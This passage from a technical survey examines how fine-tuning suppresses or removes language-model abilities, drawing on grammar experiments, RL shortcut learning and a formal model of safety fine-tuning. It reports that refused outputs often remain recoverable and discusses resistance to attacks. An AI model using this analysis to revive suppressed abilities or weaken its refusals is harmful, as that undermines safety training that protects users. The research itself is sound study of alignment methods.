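They repeated the relearning test on 91-million-parameter models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing stories with a plot twist, then trained them again on stories with twists. The table shows the share of generated stories with a twist, as judged by a classifier with 92% accuracy.

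| Training before relearning | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed twist stories | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Removed them and asked for twists in stories without any | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Removed them and relabelled foreshadowing as a twist | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Never saw twist stories | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models that start at 12%. The one that had once been able to write twists relearned faster at first, but the other had caught up by 3,000 steps. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each probably comes from only about 16 stories, and the difference at 30 steps may be nine stories against five. The loss on twist stories is better evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, the fine-tuned models reached a loss that the model without earlier experience never reached.

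### A grammar with half its rules deleted

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their counting models for 10,000 steps, which may be too few to see an ability disappear. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned for up to 10 million steps in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* and tracked outputs and representations separately.

They used the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of PCFGs in which every string has the same tree shape. In their main grammars, one symbol at the top expands into two symbols, then four, eight and finally sixteen, which are the visible tokens. Each level has 24 possible symbols. In the smallest of these grammars, each symbol can expand into any of six pairs. No two symbols share a pair, so every string has exactly one parse. Each tree has 15 expansions, so there are 24 × 6¹⁵, or about 11 trillion, possible strings.

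For fine-tuning, Luo and colleagues kept three of the six pairs for every symbol at every level and deleted the rest. This left 24 × 3¹⁵ strings, or about 344 million. All of them were also valid in the original grammar, so the model only had to stop using the deleted rules and had no new ones to learn.

Suppose the symbol P can expand into ab or cd, and the grammar used for fine-tuning drops the cd expansion. The original model can write cd where a P belongs, and can recognise cd as a P when it appears earlier in the string. The fine-tuning data discourages writing cd, because only ab appears in its place, but nothing in the data trains the model to stop recognising cd.

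To measure the first ability, Luo and colleagues sampled 8,192 strings from the model and parsed them with the original grammar. They then calculated what share of the expansions at each level used a deleted rule.

To measure recognition, they took a string made with kept rules and replaced one symbol's expansion with a deleted expansion of the same symbol. They compared the model's final vectors for the two strings at the second-to-last position. A similarity near 1 means the model treats the two expansions as interchangeable. For comparison, they replaced the symbol with a different one. If swapping in a deleted expansion changes the vector as much as swapping in a different symbol, the model no longer recognises the expansion.

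### Fast suppression

Before fine-tuning, the model used deleted rules in about half of its expansions. This share soon fell to nearly zero at every level, starting with level 1, just above the tokens, and ending with level 4 at the top. The time for level *l* was proportional to

m_keep^(l/2),

where m_keep is the number of expansions kept for each symbol. With three kept, this gives 1.7, 3, 5.2 and 9 for the four levels, so suppression takes about 5.2 times as long at level 4 as at level 1.

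Recognition lasted far longer. The similarity stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more training steps, then fell at about the same time at all three levels tested. Until then, the model also predicted the last token well when most of the preceding text used deleted rules.

When Luo and colleagues supplied the first half of a string that used deleted rules, the model still generated the second half almost entirely with kept rules. The second half usually fitted the first, so the model must have interpreted the deleted rules correctly. Much later in fine-tuning, it began to generate second halves that didn't fit.

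### Why higher levels take longer

Luo and colleagues explain the differences between levels with a simplified model in which only the output map learns. The first update is proportional to the change in the correct next-token probabilities. At level 1, a token has about six partners, each with probability 1/6. After the deletion, three have probability 1/3 and the other three have probability 0. All six probabilities change by 1/6, so the sum of the squared changes is 6 × 1/36 = 1/6.

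At higher levels, many different expansions lie between the deleted rule and the visible token, and their effects partly average out. The sum of the squared changes is then approximately

1/m_keep^l − 1/m^l,

where m is the original number of expansions. The strength of the training signal is the square root of this, which is 0.41 at level 1 and 0.11 at level 4. If the time needed is inversely proportional to the signal, level 4 should take about 3.8 times as long as level 1.

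The figure of 5.2 leaves out the second term, which is negligible only if fine-tuning deletes most of the rules. In these experiments it deletes half. The simplified theory also fits the higher levels poorly. Luo and colleagues trained a linear approximation of the full transformer, and it matched the real timing only at level 1. They call explaining the other levels an open problem. The formula is therefore better supported as a description of the measurements than as a prediction from theory.

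Learning the rules depends much more on the level than suppressing them does. With six expansions per symbol, learning level 4 takes about 6² = 36 times as much pretraining data as learning level 2, while suppressing it takes only about three times as long. Luo and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning is less sensitive to the level because it can reuse representations that pretraining had to build.

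### Slow loss through random drift

Recognition eventually fails even though nothing in the fine-tuning data discourages it. Luo and colleagues propose that random noise in the weight updates slowly damages it. Each update uses a small random batch of strings, so the updates keep fluctuating even after the model's outputs have settled.

They tested this by changing the learning rate, η. Their training algorithm, Adam, changes each weight by roughly η per step, regardless of the gradient's size. After t steps, a weight has moved about ηt if the steps all point the same way, but only about η√t if their directions are random, because random steps partly cancel. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for consistent steps and 1/η² for random ones.

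Tripling the learning rate should therefore make suppression three times faster and the loss of recognition nine times faster. Results at three learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.0003, matched both predictions.

This also means that a higher learning rate brings the times for suppression and drift closer together. Multiplying it by ten makes suppression ten times faster but drift a hundred times faster, so the ratio of drift time to suppression time falls by a factor of ten. A similar effect might explain why Jain and colleagues could not revive the counting ability after fine-tuning at their highest learning rate. However, they trained the compiled model with a different algorithm, whose steps do depend on the size of the gradient, so the formula may not apply.

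Another possible cause is that fine-tuning damages recognition as a side effect of continually lowering the probability of deleted rules. To rule this out, Luo and colleagues changed the loss to ignore any wrong token that was already less than about 1/3,000 as likely as the top token. The use of deleted rules then leveled off at a small value, but recognition declined on exactly the same schedule as before.

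Weight decay can speed up the loss of recognition, because it pulls all the weights towards zero, away from their pretrained values. With learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, this takes about 1/(ηλ) steps, or about 100,000 steps for η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. If random drift would take longer than this, recognition fails sooner; otherwise weight decay makes little difference.

Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values has the opposite effect, and a strong enough pull preserved recognition for the whole experiment. The model needed only a small change in its weights to stop using deleted rules, and neither method noticeably changed how quickly it did so. The pull could therefore help suppress an output while preserving the knowledge behind it, but it is unsuitable when the goal is to remove that knowledge too.

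### Does fast relearning show that an ability survived?

Luo and colleagues also retrained fine-tuned models on the full grammar, using checkpoints from one training run. When recognition was still intact, rules at levels 2 to 4 returned faster than an untrained model could learn them, with the greatest advantage at the highest levels. After recognition had failed, only rules at the top level did.

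At level 1, however, a fine-tuned model took longer to relearn the deleted rules than an untrained model needed to learn them, even when the fine-tuned model could still recognise them perfectly. An untrained model learns these rules within very few steps, while a fine-tuned model first has to undo the suppression. At every level, relearning began to slow down before recognition declined, because continued fine-tuning made the deleted rules less and less probable.

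Fast relearning is good evidence that something useful survived, but slow relearning doesn't prove that the model lost it. In the counting experiment, part of the 3,000 steps may have gone into undoing suppression, so comparing them with the 4,500 steps could understate how much of the original ability remained. The probe and pruning results avoid this problem because they don't depend on how long retraining takes.

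In their main experiment, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned only on narrower versions of the original data. In another, they replaced all the rules at one level with newly drawn ones, and the model could no longer make good predictions that depended on that level or the ones above it. It had to relearn those levels one after another, and recovery took longer when the replaced level was lower. This shows that contradicting old rules disrupts a model's predictions more than leaving some of them out. It is unclear whether the old representations survived, because the model was tested only on the new grammar.

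### From deleted rules to a deleted language

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with natural language. They trained a 34-million-parameter model on documents whose sentences switched randomly between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French almost disappeared from its output well before step 100.

To test whether the model still understood French, they compared its vectors for each sentence before and after shuffling the inner words. Very similar vectors mean the model no longer distinguishes a coherent sentence from a jumble. For French, this similarity rose sharply only after step 100. Until then, French context also helped the model predict English sentences as much as English context did, but by the end of fine-tuning it hardly helped.

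Retraining on French from step 100 restored the model's French almost immediately. Retraining from step 1,000 took nearly as long as teaching French to a model trained only on English. By step 1,000, the model had trained on about 33 million tokens of English, or 1% of the amount used in pretraining. The model therefore still understood French after it stopped producing it, but for a much shorter time than deleted rules persisted after being suppressed in the grammar.

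The results were similar for English and Turkish, which share less structure, and with either language removed. But Luo and colleagues report no learning-rate comparison for these models, so the experiment doesn't show whether random drift was also the cause. They also fine-tuned code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on a single style of indentation or string formatting, and found a similar separation only in limited cases.

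### Learning a new grammar from examples

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a language it has never seen, as can examples in the prompt (in-context learning). *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. Its six languages combine two grammars with three alphabets. The models saw between 1 and 1,024 example strings and received no instructions.

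In one grammar, the lowest-level symbols expand as follows, with equal probabilities:

| Symbol | Expansions |
|---|---|
| A10 | 31 or 123 |
| A11 | 65 or 645 |
| A12 | 87 or 987 |

Higher-level symbols arrange these in various orders. For example, A14 can become A11 A10 A12, which can produce 653187.

Ghosh and colleagues made invalid strings by changing, adding or removing one token in a valid string, then measured how well each model's loss separated valid strings from invalid ones. Their score, AUC, is the probability that a random valid string has a lower loss than a random invalid one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC is more informative than the loss on valid strings alone, which can fall even when the model assigns nearby invalid strings just as much probability.

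| Model family | Fine-tuning, average over 1 to 1,024 examples | In-context learning, up to 32 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Opt | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Gemma | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Pythia | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

With about 512 examples, fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99. The two columns use different numbers of examples, so comparing them overstates the advantage of fine-tuning. With equal numbers, fine-tuning still did better in most models, but in-context learning came close in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. In-context learning also depended more on which tokens the language used, and did worst with tokens that were rare in pretraining.

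The two methods' losses on the same test strings were positively correlated, but the correlation tended to weaken as the number of examples grew. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the methods learn similar patterns at first and then diverge as they learn the language better.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested the models on versions of the language with one to five changed rules, such as 132 in place of 123. Fine-tuning and in-context learning both did well only on the version with one change, and neither was clearly better. They describe this as a test of generalisation, but a model that has learned the original grammar perfectly should treat 132 as an error, so a low score on versions with more changes may partly reflect good learning of the original rules. On a natural-language inference dataset, by contrast, fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on both familiar and unfamiliar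 genres.

A high AUC also doesn't guarantee that a model can write valid strings. The model might rank a correct string above one with a single error and still make an error in most of the strings it generates. Ghosh and colleagues' main comparison therefore measures how well models learn to distinguish valid from invalid strings, but not how reliably either method would steer their output.

### Rewarding only the final answer

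Reinforcement learning needs no example solutions, because the model generates its own attempts and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, used reinforcement learning to train a 12-layer transformer to simplify strings.

Their grammar has 20 letters, each of which can expand into one to three longer strings. For instance, q can become nd, s can become iq, and a can become qs. A contraction replaces one of these strings with its letter. In pretraining, the model saw random sequences of single expansions and contractions. In the new task, it had to reduce a long string to one target letter. For example, three contractions reduce ndiq to a (ndiq → qiq → qs → a).

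The model had only 256 tokens in which to write its solution. At difficulty 1, there was room for all the single contractions. Difficulty 2 required one contraction more than would fit, difficulty 3 required two more, and so on up to difficulty 5, so the model had to find shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues checked every rewrite with a program and sorted them into four types:

| Type | Example | Explanation |
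|---|---|---|
| Primitive | iq → s | Reverses one rule |
| Macro | qiq → a | Combines iq → s and qs → a |
| Parallel | ndiq → qs | Applies nd → q and iq → s at once |
| Spurious | ndi → q | No series of contractions gives this result |

The reward was 1 if the solution had the right format and ended with the target letter, and 0 otherwise. The individual rewrites did not have to be valid, so a model could earn the reward with invalid ones. How easy this would be depends on whether the model could see the target letter. According to the main text, it saw only the string, but according to an appendix it also saw the target letter.

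### Shortcuts that the pretrained model almost never found

Before reinforcement learning, the model had 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per difficulty level. It solved 62.5% at difficulty 1, 18.75% at difficulty 2, 6.25% at difficulty 3 and none at difficulties 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning on only the first three levels, it could solve problems at all five within 16 attempts.

At first, reinforcement learning mainly made the model better at primitive contractions. Macros began to increase after about 5,000 training steps and outnumbered primitive contractions by about step 12,500. Parallel contractions appeared later. By the end, most of the macros the model used were ones it had found earlier in training, so it was reusing a set of shortcuts rather than finding new ones by luck each time.

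For comparison, Abdulsalam and colleagues tried rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate only its successful attempts. Results improved faster at first but then levelled off. The model also produced many more spurious rewrites; it tried many shortcuts, but too few were valid.

Their reinforcement learning method, GRPO, compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem. Suppose n of G attempts succeed. After normalisation, each success gets a weight of √((G − n)/n) and each failure gets −√(n/(G − n)). If a certain rewrite appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, adding up the weights shows that GRPO makes it more likely when

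k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

is positive, and less likely when it is negative.

For example, suppose two of four attempts succeed, and a spurious rewrite appears in one success and both failures. The share of successes containing the rewrite minus the share of failures containing it is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the rewrite less likely. Rejection fine-tuning would train the model on the rewrite along with the rest of the successful attempt.

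This calculation leaves out some parts of the real training update. GRPO would also reinforce a spurious rewrite that reliably earned the reward, just as it would any other successful step. The method presumably worked here because most invalid rewrites led to strings that the model could not reduce to the target. GRPO gets no signal from a problem if every attempt at it fails, so the model probably had to discover shortcuts on problems it could already sometimes solve.

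### What pretraining has to provide

Pretraining strongly affected whether shortcuts emerged, much as small changes in training data determined which rule the bracket models learned. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the pretraining data favoured contractions over expansions. If a string allows three expansions and one contraction, equal weights give the contraction a probability of 1/4. Multiplying its weight by 4 raises that probability to 4/7 and makes runs of contractions more likely.

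Models pretrained with low weights never reliably developed macros or parallel contractions. To find out why, the researchers made a dataset with as many contractions as one of the more successful versions, but in shorter runs. Reinforcement learning on a model pretrained with this data worked about as badly as with the lowest weight, so seeing enough separate contractions was not sufficient and the model needed practice at sustained reduction.

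These controls make the experiment better evidence of learning than the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, who used existing models and so could not control their pretraining data. Abdulsalam and colleagues know that pretraining contained only single expansions and contractions, but they can't show that the pretrained model was incapable of solving the hardest problems. A model with a 1 in 5,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail to solve it in 1,024 attempts about 81% of the time.

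They also don't report whether reinforcement learning weakened the model's ability to expand strings, which the new task never required, so their experiment can show what a model learns but not what it forgets. The deleted-rules experiment has the opposite limitation, because its fine-tuning data contained nothing new to learn.

### Shortcuts in a larger model

Abdulsalam and colleagues then tested Qwen3-4B, a pretrained 4-billion-parameter language model, on simplifying Boolean circuits. They replaced the names of the logical operations with unfamiliar tokens and first taught the model to remove one operation at a time. They then trained it using GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers, with a limit of 128 tokens.

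At the four difficulties that required shortcuts, the model trained with GRPO solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. Before GRPO, it rarely solved any of these circuits, even with 1,024 attempts. A program confirmed that every step in the successful solutions was valid.

The table shows how often the model correctly applied four shortcuts on new circuits where they were useful. X and Y stand for any expression, and ⊕ means exclusive-or.

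| Shortcut | Needed during GRPO training | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model could not have simply memorised strings. The first three shortcuts each contain a part that always has the same value, such as Y ⊕ Y, which is always false. The fourth contains no such part, and the model never applied it.

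## A grammar-based model of safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning trains a chat model to refuse some requests while still answering the rest. Whether a request is harmful often depends on a combination of words, and people can disagree about it. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built a formal version of the problem in which a program can determine the correct label for every input. In their small models, safety fine-tuning changed the weights in a way that mainly affected unsafe inputs. They repeated only some of their experiments on real chat models.

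### Operators, operands and a null token

Each input combines operators, which specify a task, with an operand, the string they act on. In "design a bomb", the operator is "design" and the operand is "bomb". Either word can also appear in a harmless request, such as one to design a cycle or give the history of bombs.

In the formal version, an operator is a one-to-one map on symbols, and the operand is a string of 15 to 25 symbols from a PCFG. The model must output the transformed string. If the combination of operator and operand is unsafe, safety fine-tuning trains the model to output a null token at every position instead. These null tokens represent stock refusals such as "I can't assist".

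A miniature version needs only the symbols 1 to 4. Suppose the grammar's "cycle" symbol expands into 12 or 21, and its "bomb" symbol expands into 34 or 43. The operator "design" changes 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 1. The operator "history" swaps 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The only unsafe combination is "design" with a bomb string.

| Input | Label | Output before safety fine-tuning | Output after |
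|---|---|---|---|
| design 12 | safe | 23 | 23 |
| design 34 | unsafe | 41 | null null |
| history 34 | safe | 43 | 43 |

In the full version, every input has two operators, which the model applies one after the other. For example, "design" followed by "history" turns 12 into 23 and then into 14.

For safety fine-tuning, each operand is generated from one symbol at the third of the grammars' six levels, and Jain and colleagues divided these symbols into two groups. Of the ten operators used in this stage, two are safe with both groups, two are unsafe with both, and six are safe with the first group but unsafe with the second. This imitates real requests, where a word like "destroy" signals harm more often than "design" does.

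The models had six layers and about 3 million parameters. They first learned four grammars and the operators over 100,000 training steps. The same operator token stood for different maps in different grammars, so the models had to use the context to tell which map applied. Safety fine-tuning then took 10,000 steps, at a learning rate of either 0.0001 or 0.00001.

### Three training objectives

Let L(y) be the model's cross-entropy loss on an answer y. Each training example has a preferred answer p and a less preferred answer r. For a safe input, p is the transformed string and r is the null answer. For an unsafe input, they swap roles. The study compared three methods:

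- *Supervised fine-tuning* minimises L(p).
- *Unlearning* minimises L(p) − γL(r).
- *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) maximises log σ(β[L₀(p) − L(p)] − γ[L₀(r) − L(r)]), where L₀ is the loss before safety fine-tuning and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Supervised fine-tuning only makes the preferred answer more likely, while unlearning also directly makes the other answer less likely. Since L(r) can grow without limit, γ has to be small. The researchers used 0.1 at the higher learning rate and 0.01 at the lower one.

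DPO measures both changes relative to the starting model. Suppose β = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the loss on p falls from 5 to 1, and the loss on r rises from 1 to 6. The expression inside σ is then 0.1 × 4 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.45, and the objective rises from −0.69 to −0.49. Standard DPO uses the same coefficient for both answers, but here the less preferred answer gets a tenth or a fiftieth of the preferred answer's weight, depending on the learning rate.

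All six resulting models were at least 98.6% accurate on safe inputs and gave the null token at least 99.6% of the time on unsafe ones. They differed much more in how accurately they could still produce the forbidden answer to an unsafe input:

| Method | Higher learning rate | Lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 5.0% | 31.2% |
| DPO | 11.8% | 40.7% |
| Supervised | 51.6% | 72.8% |

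Each of these figures, added to the same model's refusal rate, exceeds 100%, so the two scores must come from different test conditions. Still, the table suggests that models with nearly identical refusal rates can differ greatly in how strongly they suppress the forbidden answer.

### Safe and unsafe inputs form separate clusters

To see how the models tell the inputs apart, Jain and colleagues averaged each layer's feedforward activations over safe inputs and over unsafe inputs. Call these averages μ_S and μ_U. They scored each activation h by

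τ = ‖h − μ_U‖ − ‖h − μ_S‖,

which is positive if h is closer to the safe average. For example, if μ_S = 0 and μ_U = 4 on a line, an activation at 1 scores 3 − 1 = 2, and one at 3 scores −2.

After safety fine-tuning, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, especially in the later layers. The clusters were farther apart after unlearning and DPO than after supervised fine-tuning, and farther apart at the higher learning rate. Clustering without labels also recovered the two groups in the later layers. Similarly, *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained small models to refuse one of two copying tasks and located refusal mainly in the last two layers.

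The clusters alone are weak evidence about the mechanism. A model that writes null tokens for some inputs and ordinary symbols for others must have different activations for them shortly before the output, so any successful method would produce some separation in those activations.

The clusters also had different shapes. The singular values of a cluster's covariance matrix give its variance along perpendicular directions. In the last layer, after DPO at the higher learning rate, the top singular value made up more than 62% of the total for unsafe inputs and 12% for safe ones. Fine-tuning had stretched the unsafe cluster along one direction and left the shape of the safe cluster almost unchanged. This direction describes how unsafe inputs differ from each other, so it is not necessarily the direction that *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) adds to chat models'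 activations to make them refuse harmless requests.

### What the weight change responds to and what it adds

Let W be the first matrix in a layer's feedforward step before safety fine-tuning, and let ΔW be the change that fine-tuning makes to it. Four sets of directions describe what a matrix does:

- The *row space* contains the input directions that affect its output.
- The *null space* contains the input directions it ignores.
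- The *column space* contains all the outputs it can produce.
- The *left null space* contains the output directions perpendicular to all of those, which it can never produce.

For example, suppose W maps (x, y) to (x, 0), and ΔW maps (x, y) to (0, y). A safe input (1, 0) gives (1, 0) both before and after fine-tuning. An unsafe input (1, 1) gives the same output as the safe one before fine-tuning, but gives (1, 1) after. Later layers can use the new second component as a signal to refuse.

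Jain and colleagues found an approximate version of this pattern in the last two layers. The outputs of ΔW were mostly in the left null space of W. Unsafe inputs had large components along the most important directions in the row space of ΔW, while ΔW had almost no effect on safe inputs. The contrast was greater with stronger methods such as DPO and with the higher learning rate.

The matrix's shape accounts for part of the first result. W maps 192 dimensions to 768, so its column space has at most a quarter of the output space's dimensions. On average, a random output vector would have at least three quarters of its squared length outside the column space, so the perpendicular part would be about 0.87 times as long as the whole vector. The comparison with a baseline is therefore more informative. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on ordinary instructions with no refusals, much less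 of the weight change lay outside the column space. They found the same pattern in the second feedforward matrix, which maps 768 dimensions back to 192 and could in principle produce outputs in every direction.

If one direction dominates, ΔW has a simple effect on an input h:

ΔWh ≈ s(v · h)u,

where v is the input direction it detects, u is the output direction it adds, and s is its strength. With s = 5, an unsafe input with v · h = 0.8 receives 4u, while a safe one with v · h = 0.02 receives only 0.1u. The weight change therefore works like a steering vector whose strength depends on the input.

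*AlphaSteer* (2025) deliberately builds this kind of selectivity into language models. Its steering vector is a linear function of the current activation, constrained to stay small on benign prompts. Increasing the vector's strength made the models resist more attacks without losing performance on ordinary tasks, while other steering methods did worse on those tasks. This shows that full-size models can refuse selectively in this way, but not that ordinary safety training makes them do so.

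Like the wrappers in Jain's earlier counting experiments, the weight change ΔW is a small addition to abilities that the model keeps. It hardly affects the unsafe inputs that evade refusal, because their activations resemble those of safe inputs.

Safety fine-tuning also made the output less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs and more sensitive to changes in safe ones. Jain and colleagues measured sensitivity as the length of the gradient of the top output score with respect to the input. Sensitivity for unsafe inputs dropped most after DPO and unlearning. The researchers point out that some drop is expected, because the correct output for unsafe inputs hardly varies.

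### Scaling the weight change

The findings so far mostly describe differences between models. To test the effect of the weight change directly, the researchers varied its strength, a, using the weights

W + a(ΔW).

Setting a = 0 gives the model before safety fine-tuning, and a = 1 gives the model after it. The experiments covered ten values of a from 0 to 1.5.

Between 0 and 1, the two clusters moved further apart, the variance of the unsafe cluster became more concentrated in one direction, and the output became less sensitive to changes in unsafe inputs. All three trends continued beyond 1.

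A gradual change in activations can still cause a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose the model refuses when the null token has the highest score, and that it starts 3 points behind the best alternative. At full strength, ΔW raises the null token's score by 4 points on a typical unsafe input, 2.5 on an unusual one and 0.1 on a safe one. If the effects are linear, the model starts refusing the typical unsafe input once ΔW passes three quarters of its full strength, but never refuses the other two.

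| a | Typical unsafe input | Unusual unsafe input | Safe input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1.75 | −2.95 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −2.9 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.75 | −2.85 |

The model starts refusing the typical unsafe input at a = 0.75 and the unusual one at a = 1.2, but it still answers the safe input at 1.5. Extrapolating beyond a = 1 could therefore correct some failures, if ΔW has at least a moderate effect on them.

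In the experiments, extrapolation clearly helped only the models trained with supervised fine-tuning. They became more resistant to attacks and lost little accuracy on safe inputs. The DPO and unlearning models showed no such improvement, possibly because these methods had already moved the weights about as far in this direction as was useful.

Adding the weight change produced by unlearning to a supervised model made that model more resistant to attacks while preserving its accuracy on safe inputs. Gradually moving a supervised model's weights toward those of an unlearning model had a similar effect.

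### Extrapolating the weights of chat models

In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the same formula to twelve open chat models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. The starting models had already learned to follow instructions, and the weight change came from later training on human or AI preferences. They used values of a from 1.1 to 1.5, choosing the best one for each model with a separate reward model.

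Their explanation is that training often stops too early. If θ is the trained model's weights, Δθ is the change from training, and Q measures quality, then for a small extra step

Q(θ + (a − 1)Δθ) ≈ Q(θ) + (a − 1)∇Q · Δθ.

Quality improves if it is still rising in the direction of Δθ when training ends.

All twelve models improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Win rates rose by 0.9 to 10.1 percentage points. But extrapolation also strengthens unwanted tendencies, such as giving longer answers, which GPT-4 often favours. With the benchmark's correction for length, the 10.1-point gain falls to 2.4 points.

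The choice of starting model also matters. When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated from a pretrained model through its instruction-tuned version, the results got worse. They suggest that instruction tuning doesn't naturally optimise for human preferences, so extrapolating its weight change doesn't bring the model closer to them.

These benchmarks measure general answer quality and provide little evidence about refusal. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) tests selective refusal more directly. One of its methods adds a scaled difference between two fine-tuned models to the weights, while another edits only a selected circuit. When both methods were tuned so that models refused harmful requests at similar rates, adding the scaled difference almost always led to more refusals of harmless requests. A weight difference in a real model can therefore be much less selective than ΔW was in the grammar experiments.

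### Which findings held in Llama

To compare with real models, Jain and colleagues used pretrained and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. They wrote about 50 safe and unsafe instructions by hand and used GPT-4 to expand them to 500 of each kind. Like the formal inputs, each instruction combined an operator with an operand.

In their slides for the paper, Jain and colleagues say that they verified "some" of their claims on Llama. The table shows which ones.

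| Finding | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe inputs form separate clusters | Repeated | Repeated |
| The weight change adds new output directions | Repeated | Not reported |
| Activations for unsafe inputs change direction more | Repeated | Not reported |
| Clusters move apart as a increases | Repeated | Not reported |
| The weight change responds mainly to unsafe inputs | Not reported | Not reported |
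| One direction dominates the unsafe cluster (62% against 12%) | Not reported | Not reported |
| Output becomes less sensitive to changes in unsafe inputs | Not reported | Not reported |
| The three training methods differ in strength | Not reported | Not reported |
| Extrapolation improves resistance to attacks | Not reported | Not reported |

The most important missing experiment is a direct test on Llama of whether the weight change responds mainly to unsafe inputs. In Llama-2, activations for unsafe inputs changed direction more than those for safe inputs, but this is indirect evidence.

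The Llama-2 results also mix the effects of safety training with those of instruction tuning. Meta had not officially released a version with instruction tuning alone, so the researchers subtracted the pretrained weights from those of the chat model. The difference includes everything the model learned about following instructions as well as what it learned about refusing them.

The instructions may have been easier to classify than the formal inputs. Four of the paper's five unsafe examples use the verbs "hijack", "steal", "injure" or "poison". Only "design" appears in both the safe and unsafe examples. If the full dataset is similar, a model could often identify unsafe instructions from the verb alone, so the clusters do not show that Llama combines operator and operand.

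### Does a separate safety subspace exist?

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this account. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and identified the main directions in which safety training changed the weights. They then fine-tuned the models further, on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new update that lay along those directions.

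The safety directions made both the mathematics training and the harmful training more effective than random directions did. When the researchers mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the safety directions from the update, mathematical ability and harmfulness both fell. They conclude that these directions strongly affect behaviour in general and are not specific to safety.

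They also compared the activations for mathematics prompts with those for two sets of harmful prompts. The subspaces for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics subspace.

This does not rule out separate clusters, because two clusters can lie far apart in the same subspace. For example, points near (5, 0) and points near (−5, 0) have the same main direction, so their subspaces overlap almost completely, but the sign of the first coordinate separates them.

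The results on weights are harder to compare because Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether other training could also use the output directions of safety updates, while Jain and colleagues asked which inputs activate a safety update. An update could respond mainly to unsafe inputs and still write to output directions that are useful for mathematics. Measuring how strongly the updates in real models respond to safe and unsafe prompts would directly test whether they respond mainly to unsafe ones.

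### What the null token and the clean label leave out

The formal task has only two correct outcomes, a complete answer or a string of null tokens. Real models can also give part of an answer or suggest a safer alternative. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that penalises unsafe outputs according to their severity and rewards helpfulness within safety limits. In a comparison with the earlier model o3, GPT-5, which had this training, was safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and its remaining failures were less severe. The null token can't represent this approach, which judges the content of the output rather than classifying the input as safe or unsafe.

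Using one null token for every refusal may also exaggerate some of the findings. If all unsafe inputs require the same output, preserving other differences between their activations does little to lower the training loss. This could contribute to both the dominant direction in the unsafe cluster and the drop in sensitivity. Researchers could test this by giving refusals their own small grammar, so that the correct refusal depends on the input.

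The label is also simpler than for real requests, because the operators and the operand determine it. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) varies the user's intent between benign, ambiguous and malicious across sets of prompts that keep the task roughly the same. The formal inputs contain no information about intent and have no degrees of harm or borderline cases.

Finally, the formal task combines recognising harm with deciding to refuse. Every unsafe input requires a null answer, so the clusters could reflect either. In real models, the two can be largely separate. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in the open model GPT-OSS had a cosine of only 0.16, so they were nearly perpendicular. A revised task could separate the two by asking the model to label some unsafe inputs as unsafe and to refuse others.

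## Enforcing an automaton or grammar during generation

Amplifying the right attention heads corrected nearly all of one kind of bracket error, but it can't guarantee that the next string will be valid. A program that blocks every rule-breaking token can guarantee this without changing the model. But blocking can lead the model to generate strings to which it assigns very low probability.

### From an automaton to a list of allowed tokens

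Before generation, the program marks every automaton state that can reach an accepting state. At each step it allows only the tokens that lead to a marked state, and it lets the model stop only in an accepting state. A token often spans several characters, so the program feeds its characters to the automaton one at a time.

Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, use the example of a text that must contain the phrase "gets cold". Three states are enough:

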